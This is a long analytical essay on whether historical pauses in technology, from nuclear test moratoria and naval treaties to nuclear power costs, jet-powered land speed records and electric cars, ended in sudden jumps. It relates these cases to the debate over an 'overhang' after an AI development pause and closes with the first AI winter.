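The three tests in 1960 were French. France had promised nothing and exploded its first bomb that February.

Designers at the weapons laboratories kept working on new warheads during the testing halt, and Los Alamos ran 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than half a pound of explosive. By the end of 1959 Eisenhower had let the formal commitment lapse, though he promised to give notice before any test, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The halt continued informally until Khrushchev ended it on 31 August 1961, after 34 months, during a crisis over Berlin.

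He had told his weapons scientists in July, so they were ready. The first Soviet explosion came the next day, and the other 58 followed before the end of the year. The United States responded with underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Britain was a reluctant participant. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from the British military or atomic scientists.

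The 178 tests in 1962 are still the record for a single year. Estimates of how much of the burst was a backlog depend on how fast the three powers would have tested without the halt. At their 1955 to 1958 average of 57 tests a year, they missed about 160 during the halt. In the sixteen months after it ended they carried out 246, about 170 more than that rate would have given, which roughly made up for the missed tests. At the 1958 rate of 116 a year, they missed about 330 and made up only about 90.

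The United States also rushed through its 1962 tests partly because it expected a ban on testing in the atmosphere, so the backlog doesn't fully explain the burst. The two busiest years before 1963 therefore both came just before an actual or expected restriction. The burst didn't start a lasting acceleration, since the world averaged 65 tests a year from 1963 to 1969.

One frontier measure, the size of the largest explosion, did jump after the halt. The largest before it was an American test in 1954, with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 million tons, which its engineers had put together in roughly four months. The bomb was too heavy to be of much military use, and it probably owed more to Khrushchev's wish to impress than to any improvements made since 1958.

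Negotiators first tried to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1958, experts from East and West concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most underground tests down to five kilotons, but nobody could always tell a small test from an earthquake. The Americans at first wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites about 20 times a year, and later would have accepted perhaps five or six visits. Khrushchev offered two or three. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which were easy to detect, and left underground tests alone. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made underground testing routine. The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 nuclear tests, 1,528 of them underground.

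### The naval treaties

Battleships take longer to build than bombs, so a backlog of them would have taken longer to clear. During the First World War the United States approved the largest naval expansion in its history. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, Japan had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour). In February 1922 both countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with Britain, France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, limited new ones to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, stopped construction for ten years. In 1930 the powers met in London and extended the halt to the end of 1936.

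The clearest annual measure is the number of battleships and battlecruisers that shipyards laid down, or began to build, for the five powers:

| Year | Ships laid down |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 14 |
| 1921 | 5 |
| 1922 | 2 |
| 1923 to 1931 | 0 each year |
| 1932 | 1 |
| 1933 | 0 |
| 1934 | 3 |
| 1935 | 1 |
| 1936 | 1 |
| 1937 | 7 |
| 1938 | 4 |
| 1939 | 6 |
| 1940 | 5 |
| 1941 | 3 |

Of the 19 ships begun in 1920 and 1921, one served as a battleship, four became aircraft carriers, and the navies scrapped or sank the rest. The treaty had less to do with the shrinking of the existing American fleet. According to the Naval Historical Center, the United States had 39 battleships at the Armistice, 22 in July 1921, four months before the talks began, and 18 in July 1923.

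Navies shifted money and effort to work the treaty still allowed. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that countries could build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines of up to 10,000 tons each. Several navies promptly built cruisers of about that size and gave their old battleships new engines and armour. Italy understated the weight of its new ships.

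Japan resented its quota, three-fifths of the American one, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits on fleet size lapsed two years later. In 1937 the five powers began seven battleships, more than in the previous fourteen years combined but only half as many as in 1920. From 1937 to 1941 they began 25, or five a year, even though some were by then at war and the rest were preparing for it.

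The later ships were faster. An American battleship begun in 1920 would have weighed 43,200 tons, carried twelve 16-inch guns and made 23 knots. The *Iowa*, begun in 1940, weighed 45,000 tons, carried nine 16-inch guns and made 33 knots. Improved boilers and turbines account for much of the added speed.

Aircraft carriers are the best candidate for an overhang. The American navy had seven fleet carriers in December 1941 and 28 in August 1945, plus 71 small escort carriers. Aircraft had improved so much since 1922 that these ships were far more useful than any carrier from the start of the treaty period. But the treaties had ended five years before Pearl Harbor, and the building boom began only after Germany defeated France in 1940. The United States would almost certainly have built a great many carriers for that war even if it had never signed a treaty.

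Total tonnage would be a fairer measure than the number of ships, but the available data combine warships with supply ships and active ships with ships in reserve. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, concludes that the treaty was good for everyone who signed it. Japan got more tonnage than it could have built in an open race, and the United States and Britain avoided falling out over naval supremacy.

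### Nuclear power

Nuclear power stalled gradually. Construction costs began rising in the late 1960s, the capacity of reactors started each year peaked in 1976, and the capacity entering service each year peaked in 1985. These dates come from *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), which covers seven countries that account for 58% of all power reactors ever built.

Lang measures the learning rate from Wright's law, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. For American reactors it was 23% until builders worldwide had started about 32 gigawatts of capacity. After that it was −94%, meaning that cost nearly doubled each time capacity doubled. Costs began rising in Canada, Europe and Asia a few years later, though less steeply. In South Korea, which started building in 1972, costs fell throughout.

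Lang then estimates that if the early rates had continued, an American reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt of capacity, about 9% of the actual $3,881 (both in 2010 dollars, excluding interest). This estimate is the source of the claim that nuclear power could cost about a tenth of what it does.

The saving combines two claims. Capacity doubled almost four times between 32 gigawatts and the 497 that builders had started by 2015. Working back from $349 along Lang's trend line, at 23% a doubling, gives a cost of about $980 at the turning point. Undoing the whole rise since then would therefore cut the cost to about a quarter. The rest of the saving assumes that costs would have kept falling at the same rate for another 45 years.

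I find the first claim more plausible than the second, because the early trend was probably too steep to last.

The first commercial reactors were very small, and moving to large ones brought one-time savings. In the mid-1960s American manufacturers also sold several plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Lang cites South Korea as evidence that fast learning can continue. Its learning rate is 33% measured against the world's capacity but only 12% against its own, and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts casts some doubt on how it kept costs down.

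Lang does not study why costs rose, but he suspects the root cause was public fear and the rules that followed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by Jeffrey Heninger, mainly blames regulators. American reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction did the most damage because builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

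Engineers at MIT reconstructed reactor costs item by item and found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of the containment building. But some of the supervision existed to satisfy inspectors, so regulation was also behind part of the soft costs. Demand mattered too, because electricity use grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. Regulation was probably the largest single cause in the United States, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole ninefold increase.

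Cheaper reactors might not have dominated the market either. AI Impacts puts the cost of new American nuclear power at $150 per megawatt-hour, including $120 for construction. At South Korean construction costs, about a quarter as high, the total would fall to $60. AI Impacts puts coal at $70 to $160 and gas at $40 to $70. At a nuclear cost of $60, switching a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would have saved around $16 billion a year and perhaps 20,000 lives, but switching from gas would have saved hardly any money. In testimony to Congress, Merrifield (2020) blamed cheap gas, along with subsidised wind and solar power, for the closure of many existing nuclear plants.

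The United States has finished only two reactors that it began after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a total cost of around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. Builders had lost much of their experience, and the long gap in construction had not produced improvements that made the reactors cheap.

The revival since then has relied heavily on old plants. Regulators cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to reopen in August 2025. The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart its undamaged reactor in 2027 and sell the power to Microsoft, and the owner of a closed plant in Iowa is aiming for a 2029 restart, with Google as a customer. In Japan, which shut all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, the giant Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant restarted a reactor in January 2026. China has about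 30 reactors under construction, far more than any other country. In May 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new licences within 18 months, and he wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028, and they criticise the loosening of safety rules to supply it. Fifty gigawatts is about half the capacity of the present American nuclear fleet, and Vogtle's reactors took around a decade to build, so most of that capacity will not arrive on time. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that local opposition could return if nearby communities carry the risks and see little of the benefit.

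### Stopping without a ban

Heninger's nuclear study is part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it would do to others. Heninger's other two subjects, geoengineering and human challenge trials, stalled without any general ban.

Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The geoengineering instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct annual cost at $1 billion to $10 billion and the annual benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion by mid-century. Volcanic eruptions show that such particles cool the Earth, but nobody has deliberately done this on any useful scale, so geoengineering is not quite feasible in the sense that Concorde was.

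For decades, journals published only one or two papers a year on solar geoengineering. In 2006 the Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay taking the idea seriously, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. This is one of the fastest recoveries from a stall in any of these cases, probably because writing a paper takes few resources and people already had ideas to write about.

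Two teams planned geoengineering field experiments in the upper atmosphere after 2010, and opposition stopped both. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes funding scarce, and small environmental groups campaigned against the experiments. Governments then say they cannot use a technology whose risks nobody has measured. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) quotes the researcher Katharine Ricke, who thinks the anxiety about such experiments is well founded because people worry about "what they will lead to next and next and next".

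The taboo does not stop people who don't care about their standing among scientists. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Mexico, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. This requires far fewer people than waiting for volunteers to catch the disease. At least 60 such trials took place between 1970 and 2018. In 2020 many researchers proposed them for Covid-19, but British scientists infected the first volunteers only in March 2021, after regulators had already approved several vaccines. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early trials would have sped up approval by one to eight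 months and saved between 720,000 and 5.8 million years of life.

That estimate may be too high. Researchers first had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, and an earlier approval saves lives only if factories have doses ready. AI Impacts' own figures also vary widely, from many thousands of lives in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* to between 100,000 and a million in the summary table of *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

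One-sided blame is the explanation that best fits challenge trials. People blame an ethics board if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it if it refuses and a vaccine arrives a month late. AI Impacts thinks the same asymmetry affects nuclear regulators. It also stresses memorable disasters, such as Chernobyl, and the influence of a few prominent scientists early in a technology's life. Limits on use can slow development as well, because builders learn to cut costs by building.

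AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its cases is that the decision-makers could not have kept most of the benefit. A drug company would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month sooner, and no single country would collect the trillions from a cooler planet. When nobody can capture the value, a modest objection may be enough to stop a technology, in which case we can learn little from these cases about technologies that make their owners rich.

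Many more cases may have left little trace. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or dropped, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies get little attention. But many of the causes on his list have little to do with restraint. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

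### The regulatory ratchet

The regulatory ratchet is the claim that temporary bans tend to last, because governments extend them or replace them with permanent rules. Part of the reasoning is that whoever lifts a ban is blamed for the next accident, while those who keep it risk less blame. A ban also prevents the experience that might show it to be unnecessary, and the companies that would lobby against it shrink or never form.

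American nuclear rules require radiation exposure to be as low as is "reasonably achievable", and what is reasonable depends partly on cost. Critics say that if reactors became cheaper, regulators could require more protection, and the savings would disappear. The rule does not force regulators to do this, but it sets no clear limit on how much protection they can require.

Six decisions with a fairly clear starting date allow a rough test:

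| Decision | Planned length | Actual length | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship halt, 1922 | 10 years | about 15 years | Unrestricted numbers |
| Nuclear test halt, 1958 | 1 year | 34 months | Record testing, then a partial ban |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Until a conference | 7 months | Rules, loosened from 1979 |
| US supersonic overland ban, 1973 | No end date | over 50 years | A proposal to repeal it |
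| California's ban on new reactors, 1976 | Until the US approves a way to dispose of waste | about 50 years | No approved method yet |
| US nuclear test halt, 1992 | 9 months | at least 33 years | A treaty that is not yet in force |

The evidence supports the claim that halts get extended well enough. All three fixed-term halts outlasted their terms, and rules replaced the recombinant DNA pause. The evidence that halts become permanent is weaker. The battleship halt and the 1958 test halt both collapsed when a rival decided it would gain by leaving. The DNA rules loosened as evidence of safety came in, and partly because scientists who wanted looser rules sat on the committees that wrote them.

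The longest-lasting restrictions are mostly domestic. Nobody could escape California's law by breaking it, and repealing it would take a vote that few politicians had reason to call. Domestic restrictions can still be reversed, though. Belgium voted in 2003 to phase out nuclear power and repealed the law in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive.

The American test halt of 1992 is harder to explain because it involved the same kind of rivalry that ended the earlier halt. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia had stopped testing, and American laboratories were learning to check old warheads with computer simulations and small experiments, so the military lost less by not testing. Congress had set an end date in the law, but President Clinton extended the halt in 1993. None of his successors has resumed testing, though President Trump called for it in October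 2025.

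## Whether stalls end in a sudden jump

The nuclear test halt ended in a burst of tests in 1961, but the battleship treaties and the pause on recombinant DNA did not end so abruptly. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched a much larger set of technologies for similar jumps. He worried that a pause in AI development would build up an overhang, and that the rapid progress afterwards would leave safety researchers less time to study each new generation of AI models. In his summary, he concluded that nothing similar had happened to another technology.

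### Several hundred graphs

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections. The Performance Curve Database, which the Santa Fe Institute hosts, has 135 entries, most of them giving a technology's average cost and output over time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has 21 case studies of technologies that might have improved suddenly, and most of its graphs plot record performance over time.

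He looked for a clear upward trend, then a flat stretch, then rapid growth that brought the technology back to the old trend. When he found that pattern, he checked the history and counted the case only if something outside the technology had caused the stall and better inputs had driven the recovery. He excluded internal stalls because a law, unlike an internal obstacle, stops people who know how to continue. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

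Only the land speed record came close to a sudden jump after a stall. Many graphs had no trend clear enough to return to, and many others showed a stall followed by growth at the old pace or slower.

### Jet cars

In the two decades before the Second World War, the land speed record rose by roughly 13 miles per hour a year. John Cobb took it to 370 mph in August 1939 and to 394 mph in 1947 in the same car. Nobody went faster until August 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a vehicle powered by a surplus fighter jet engine. By November 1965 he and his rivals had pushed the record to 601 mph. AI Impacts estimates that the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year just before the first jet car and by 164 mph a year after it.

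If the pre-war trend had continued, the record would have stood at about 680 mph in 1963 and 710 mph in 1965. The jet cars closed about 60% of the gap to that trend in a little over two years. Then progress stalled again, and the record rose by only about 30 mph in the next eighteen years.

At full speed, the engine in the 1965 car delivered roughly nine times the power of Cobb's two piston engines, but the car was only about 50% faster. Air resistance explains most of the difference, because it rises especially steeply as a car nears the speed of sound.

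The rules for official records may also have delayed the jets. Motor racing's governing body did not recognise Breedlove's 1963 run as a car record because his vehicle had three wheels and the engine drove none of them, so builders who wanted an official record had a reason to stay with ordinary engines.

No single car made an enormous leap, either. When AI Impacts fitted one straight line to all the land speed records, it found no car more than ten years ahead of the trend. When it fitted separate lines to separate periods, the largest jump equaled 25 years of progress at the trend rate.

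### Fibre optics and particle accelerators

Fibre-optic cables, measured by data rate multiplied by distance, gave the graph closest to the shape Heninger was looking for. He excluded it because the stall came from within the technology itself. Each generation of cable followed its own S-curve, and these successive curves made up the long-run trend. Late fourth-generation cables amplified the light inside the glass, instead of converting it to electricity and back, and carried many wavelengths at once. Capacity then followed the old trend for at least another decade.

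A little arithmetic shows why a generation that needs three changes at once can arrive late and then improve quickly. Suppose engineers start on three separate problems together, each takes four years on average, and each is equally likely to give way at any time. They will solve one of them after about 1.3 years on average, but the last only after

4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 7.3 years

All three solutions produce their benefits together, once the last one is found. This resembles an overhang, but it isn't caused by a ban or a war.

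Particle accelerators also followed a chain of S-curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970, and 1970 to 2010, as new designs replaced old ones. Around 1970 physicists began to collide two beams head-on at record energies. When a single beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, two beams of about 31 billion electronvolts each gave a collision energy of 62 billion, compared with about 8 billion if one beam had hit a stationary target. But AI Impacts found no jump in accelerator energy equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, probably because the energy was already rising so fast.

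### Prohibition

Of the technologies Heninger examined, only American alcohol production was banned and later fully restored. Prohibition shut it down from 1920 to 1933. During that time, foreign brewers and distillers kept working and American factories in general became much more efficient, so American producers might have restarted with far lower costs.

Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after Prohibition, but he found that Americans drank less after it than before. He took this as a sign that alcohol had not suddenly become much cheaper. But Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, governments taxed legal alcohol, and some states stayed dry for years. Any of these could have kept drinking down even if production costs had fallen sharply, so Prohibition is very weak evidence either way.

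### Why a jump might fail to come

Bans often outlast their planned length, so few technologies get a clean restart. Heninger also thinks that a ban drives away money and people. A new technology usually loses money at first and depends on investors who expect it to succeed. Even a temporary ban shows them that governments may ban it again, and they can move their money within months. People leave more slowly, but if a ban looks likely to last several years, students will choose other fields and some specialists will change careers. When the ban ends, money may come back quickly, but training or rehiring people takes longer.

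Inputs may also improve more slowly when a main buyer stops buying them, as chips might if AI developers left the market. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 forum post, extends this point to everything AI progress depends on, including better algorithms, software tools and large teams of skilled people. Demand for all of these would fall during a pause. Some of the work also has to happen in a fixed order, so extra money afterwards could not speed it up much.

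Commenters on the post replied that chipmakers would still have many customers, including video gamers and companies running existing AI models. They also doubted that governments would stop all AI research. If a law stopped only the largest training runs, most research on algorithms would continue. Both sides could be right about different pauses, since a narrow pause would let more of the inputs to AI keep improving.

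### The replies to Heninger

Several readers thought Heninger's examples supported the opposite conclusion. One asked why his answer was "No" when the land speed record had roughly followed the pattern the theory predicts. Others pointed to cases he had left out or discounted, such as American aircraft carriers after the naval treaties, though the war better explains that building boom. Heninger replied that readers were seeing only the closest matches, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like an overhang.

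His answer is fair, but the search could have missed real overhangs. It looked for a full return to the old trend, but in the simple overhang model a stalled technology recovers only part of the lost progress. A real overhang would usually end below the old trend, as the land speed record did, and a partial recovery is easy to miss by eye.

His example of nuclear power has the same problem. He points out that nobody expects deregulation to make reactors a million times cheaper, as they would be by now if the cost trend of the 1960s had continued. But the simple model does not predict that either. One reader noted that the cost of materials alone would keep the price far above that level.

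The other weakness is that the data will tend to leave out the technologies most likely to have an overhang, because abandoned technologies stop generating records of cost and output.

Another group of readers asked what was holding each technology back. One noted that the ancient world had steam-powered toys, but steam engines became useful only after centuries of progress in metalworking and physics. Every technology has some input in surplus. A shortage of aluminum is not what keeps flying cars on the ground, so nobody says they have an "aluminum overhang". Improving an input brings a sudden gain only if that input was the obstacle. If a technology mainly needs more research of its own, work has to resume at the ordinary pace. The most important example for AI is neural networks, which spread once graphics chips made them practical.

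### Electric cars

Electric cars are a good test of these replies. Around 1900 about a third of American cars were electric. They were quiet and easy to start, but they were slow, took hours to recharge, and typically went less than 80 miles on a charge. Petrol cars became far cheaper, and from 1912 an electric starter replaced the hand crank that had put off many buyers. By the mid-1930s electric cars had almost disappeared.

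This stall is hard to classify as internal or external. Buyers and investors left, which is an external cause, but they left largely because nobody could make a light enough battery.

For most of the century, batteries did little to solve that problem. General Motors' EV1 of 1996 carried about half a tonne of lead-acid batteries, which stored about 17 kilowatt-hours and took the car less than 100 miles. Sony had already introduced a better battery, the lithium-ion, for video cameras in 1991, and phone and laptop makers paid for years of improvement. Tesla's Roadster, which went on sale in 2008, ran on 6,831 small cells of the kind used in laptops. Its pack held nearly four times as much energy per kilogram as the EV1's, and its official range was 244 miles.

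This is the mechanism the overhang theory describes. Other industries improved an input for their own reasons, somebody put it into a stalled technology, and performance on one measure rose several-fold. Heninger would have struggled to find this jump, because so few electric cars were sold for most of the century that there is no continuous record to examine.

The recovery was not sudden, though. Seventeen years passed between Sony's battery and the Roadster, which cost around $100,000 and sold only about 2,500 units. Worldwide sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, then grew very fast, by about 51% a year, but still took twelve years to rise from about 120,000 in 2012 to more than 17 million in 2024.

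Battery prices had to fall by about 90% after 2010 before ordinary drivers would buy electric cars. By late in that period, carmakers had become the largest buyers of lithium-ion batteries, so their orders were driving the price down. The overhang from electronics got electric cars started but did not account for most of their later growth.

Heninger's critics are therefore right that his search could miss overhangs, and that an input developed elsewhere can revive an abandoned technology. The case gives much less support to the fear that progress will come all at once. Sony's battery was available for years before anyone used it well, and using it at scale took factories, charging points and a lot of money.

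### Knowledge lost while production stops

While inputs improve, the people who used to build a technology may forget how, or leave. The best measurements of this come from factories that slowed down rather than closed. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year.

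At first the factory's labour hours per plane fell with experience, as usual. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first, or a fall of 23% for each doubling of output. Hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, in March 1980.

Benkard's main explanation is that Lockheed laid off workers during a slump in air travel and could not get the same people back. A union agreement made this worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs as they came up, which left their old jobs to be filled. One opening could set off as many as ten moves, and many of the workers needed retraining. In 1978 Lockheed also introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, and some of the earlier experience was less useful for building it.

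A strike late in 1977 does not explain the second peak in hours per plane, which came more than two years later. The idea that Lockheed kept idle workers on its books does not explain it either, because hours per plane would then have peaked when output was lowest, not when it was rising again.

Judging from these records, Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, or nearly 40% a year. Benkard notes that such rates are hard to measure because the records of a steady programme might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. The TriStar's sharp ups and downs make it easier to tell these apart.

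Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, think the estimate is too high. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on costs at Lockheed's rival, McDonnell Douglas. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes the three economists' research on costs around strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal, which suggests that individual workers got a little rusty while the companies kept their knowledge. Supervisors and managers had continued building planes during the strikes.

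They then modelled production of the MD-80, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, and included parts shortages, which arose partly because airlines sometimes asked for parts from unfinished planes to repair the ones they were flying. The shortages explained the MD-80's costs well without any forgetting. The same approach reduced the role of forgetting in the TriStar's costs, though the economists had no direct figures for Lockheed's shortages and used a substitute measure.

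Their evidence is stronger for short interruptions than for long ones. A strike of a few months leaves the managers, suppliers and most of the workforce in place. After a stall of ten or twenty years, many of these people have retired, as NASA found when it studied the Saturn V's engines.

### Adding forgetting to the model

The simple model, in which a stall of T years ends in a jump of (1 + g)^T, where g is the input's yearly improvement, assumes that design quality stays the same while work is stopped. If the builders instead lose a fraction d of their ability each year, the factor becomes

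[(1 + g) × (1 − d)]^T

The stall then ends in a jump only if g is larger than d / (1 − d). If g is smaller, the first machine after the stall is worse than the last one before it.

The aircraft figures suggest a rough value for d. Under the traditional learning curve, labour per plane falls by 20% each time total output doubles, which means that it varies with experience to the power −0.32. If a factory keeps only 61% of its experience after a year, the labour needed for each plane rises by a factor of

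0.61^(−0.32) = 1.17

An hour of work therefore produces about 15% less than it did a year earlier. If Kleiner and his colleagues are right, the loss is much smaller.

In the earlier invented example, parts that improved by 20% a year for five years raised a machine's score from 100 to about 250. If the builders also lose 15% of their ability each year, the new machine scores only 110, so the jump almost disappears. If the parts improve by only 10% a year, the new machine scores 71, which is worse than the old one, instead of the 161 it would score without forgetting. At this rate of forgetting, parts have to improve by about 18% a year just to keep the score at 100.

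A constant rate of loss is probably too pessimistic for a long stall, because drawings, textbooks and surviving machines preserve some of what the builders knew. Suppose that they preserve half of the builders' ability and the other half decays by 15% a year, while parts improve by 5% a year. If a machine built at the start of the stall scores 100, one built after five years would score 92, after ten years 97, and after twenty years 138. Under these assumptions, performance drops at first but eventually rises above its starting level if the stall lasts long enough.

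Builders who have forgotten a lot may also improve quickly once they restart, because the early part of a learning curve is steep. On a graph, this would look like the rapid catch-up growth Heninger was looking for, even if no input had improved.

Some models of AI overhang leave out forgetting. In the pause formula of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), only compute grows while a laboratory waits, so the laboratory passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. A laboratory that lost its best engineers during the pause might not speed up in this way.

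### How often progress jumps at all

To judge whether stalls make jumps more likely, we need to know how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the AI Impacts study that supplied Heninger's case studies. The researchers took 38 measures of technical progress, worked out the trend before each new data point, and counted how many years early the point arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years' progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

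AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, but judged only 20 of them to be clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century's progress. On average, a measure saw a jump of that size about once in a thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose technologies that people thought might have jumped.

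The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no interest in jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big. AI Impacts had measured eight of the same technologies and found jumps in only three. Sempere guessed that about four of his 50 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, compared with 32% of the measures in the AI Impacts study.

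Jumps of a century or more are much rarer than stalls. The AI Impacts collection of plateaus contains about one new stall for every 47 years of data. Even if every such jump had followed a stall, only about one stall in twenty would have ended in one. The ratio is rough because the collections of plateaus and jumps both overstate how common these events are.

### How many jumps followed a stall

Neither study counted how many jumps came after a stall, but the histories of the ten largest give a rough answer:

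| Event | The record beforehand | After a stall? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure grew from 5 to 13 metres in 7,000 years | Too few records to tell |
| *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, 1858 | Warships were growing faster and faster | No |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Ships were slowly getting faster | No |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | The first cable had failed eight years earlier | Yes |
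| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, 1918 | Records are patchy | Unclear |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Liners had not beaten their 1909 record | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span grew 8% in 39 years | Nearly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives had improved slowly for centuries | No |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Aircraft were steadily getting faster | No |
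| YBCO, a superconductor, 1987 | No new record from 1973 to 1986 | Yes, a year after it ended |

Three or four of the ten jumps followed a stall. That is about what chance would produce, since stalls make up around 45% of the years in the AI Impacts collection of plateaus. Heninger's impression from his graphs was that jumps more often follow accelerating growth.

The Atlantic flight is the closest case to an overhang. In 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered a prize for the first crossing, then suspended it during the First World War. Aircraft improved greatly during the war, and in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the best liner. But Grace thinks the jump came mainly from a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without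 stopping. The war probably made the jump larger by delaying the first attempt. Even without the war, the jump would have been large, because a flying boat that Curtiss built for a crossing in 1914 would have managed roughly 60 mph, about twice the speed of a liner.

The second Atlantic telegraph also followed an external stall. The first cable worked for about a month, and the businessman Cyrus Field then took eight years to raise money and lay one that lasted. Better inputs helped: the new cable was about twice as heavy, and the only ship big enough to carry all of it, the *Great Eastern*, had not yet made its first voyage when the first cable was laid. But most of the jump came from sending messages by electricity instead of by ship, and it would have happened in 1858 if that cable had survived.

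With superconductors, no input had been waiting. Physicists had taken the leading theory to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that did so at around that temperature, in a family that had seemed unpromising. Others soon tried related ceramics, and one of them, YBCO, superconducted above 90 kelvin.

The jumps were more closely linked to the pace of progress afterward than to the pace before. Fifteen of the 38 measures changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and 5.7 degrees a year after it. A technology that jumps is therefore more likely than usual to keep improving quickly, and may go well past its old trend. Grace calls this a quick observation that still needs checking.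 Land speed is an exception, since the jet cars made their gains in two years and then stopped.

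## Earlier stalls in AI research and how they ended

Governments and companies have twice withdrawn much of their funding from AI research, in periods that researchers call "AI winters". Neural networks spent more than twenty years on the margins of the field before coming to dominate it. Their revival is the closest parallel in AI's history to the jet cars, because it relied on a chip that others had improved for another purpose.

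### The first winter

Early AI researchers predicted rapid progress. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University used a computer to translate about sixty Russian sentences, with a vocabulary of 250 words, and the organisers expected to solve machine translation within five years. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

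Their programs worked on small problems and failed on larger ones. Many of them searched through combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, a six-step problem has a million combinations and a twelve-step problem has a trillion.

Machine translation was the first area of AI research to lose funding. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at higher cost than people, and the government sharply cut funding for the research. The field revived only around 1990, with statistical methods.

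In Britain, the head of the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to review AI research. The AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill's 1973 report was damning, and the council stopped supporting AI at most British universities. A large British programme began only in 1983. In the United States, military funding for AI shrank as the Vietnam War ended. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates this first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980.

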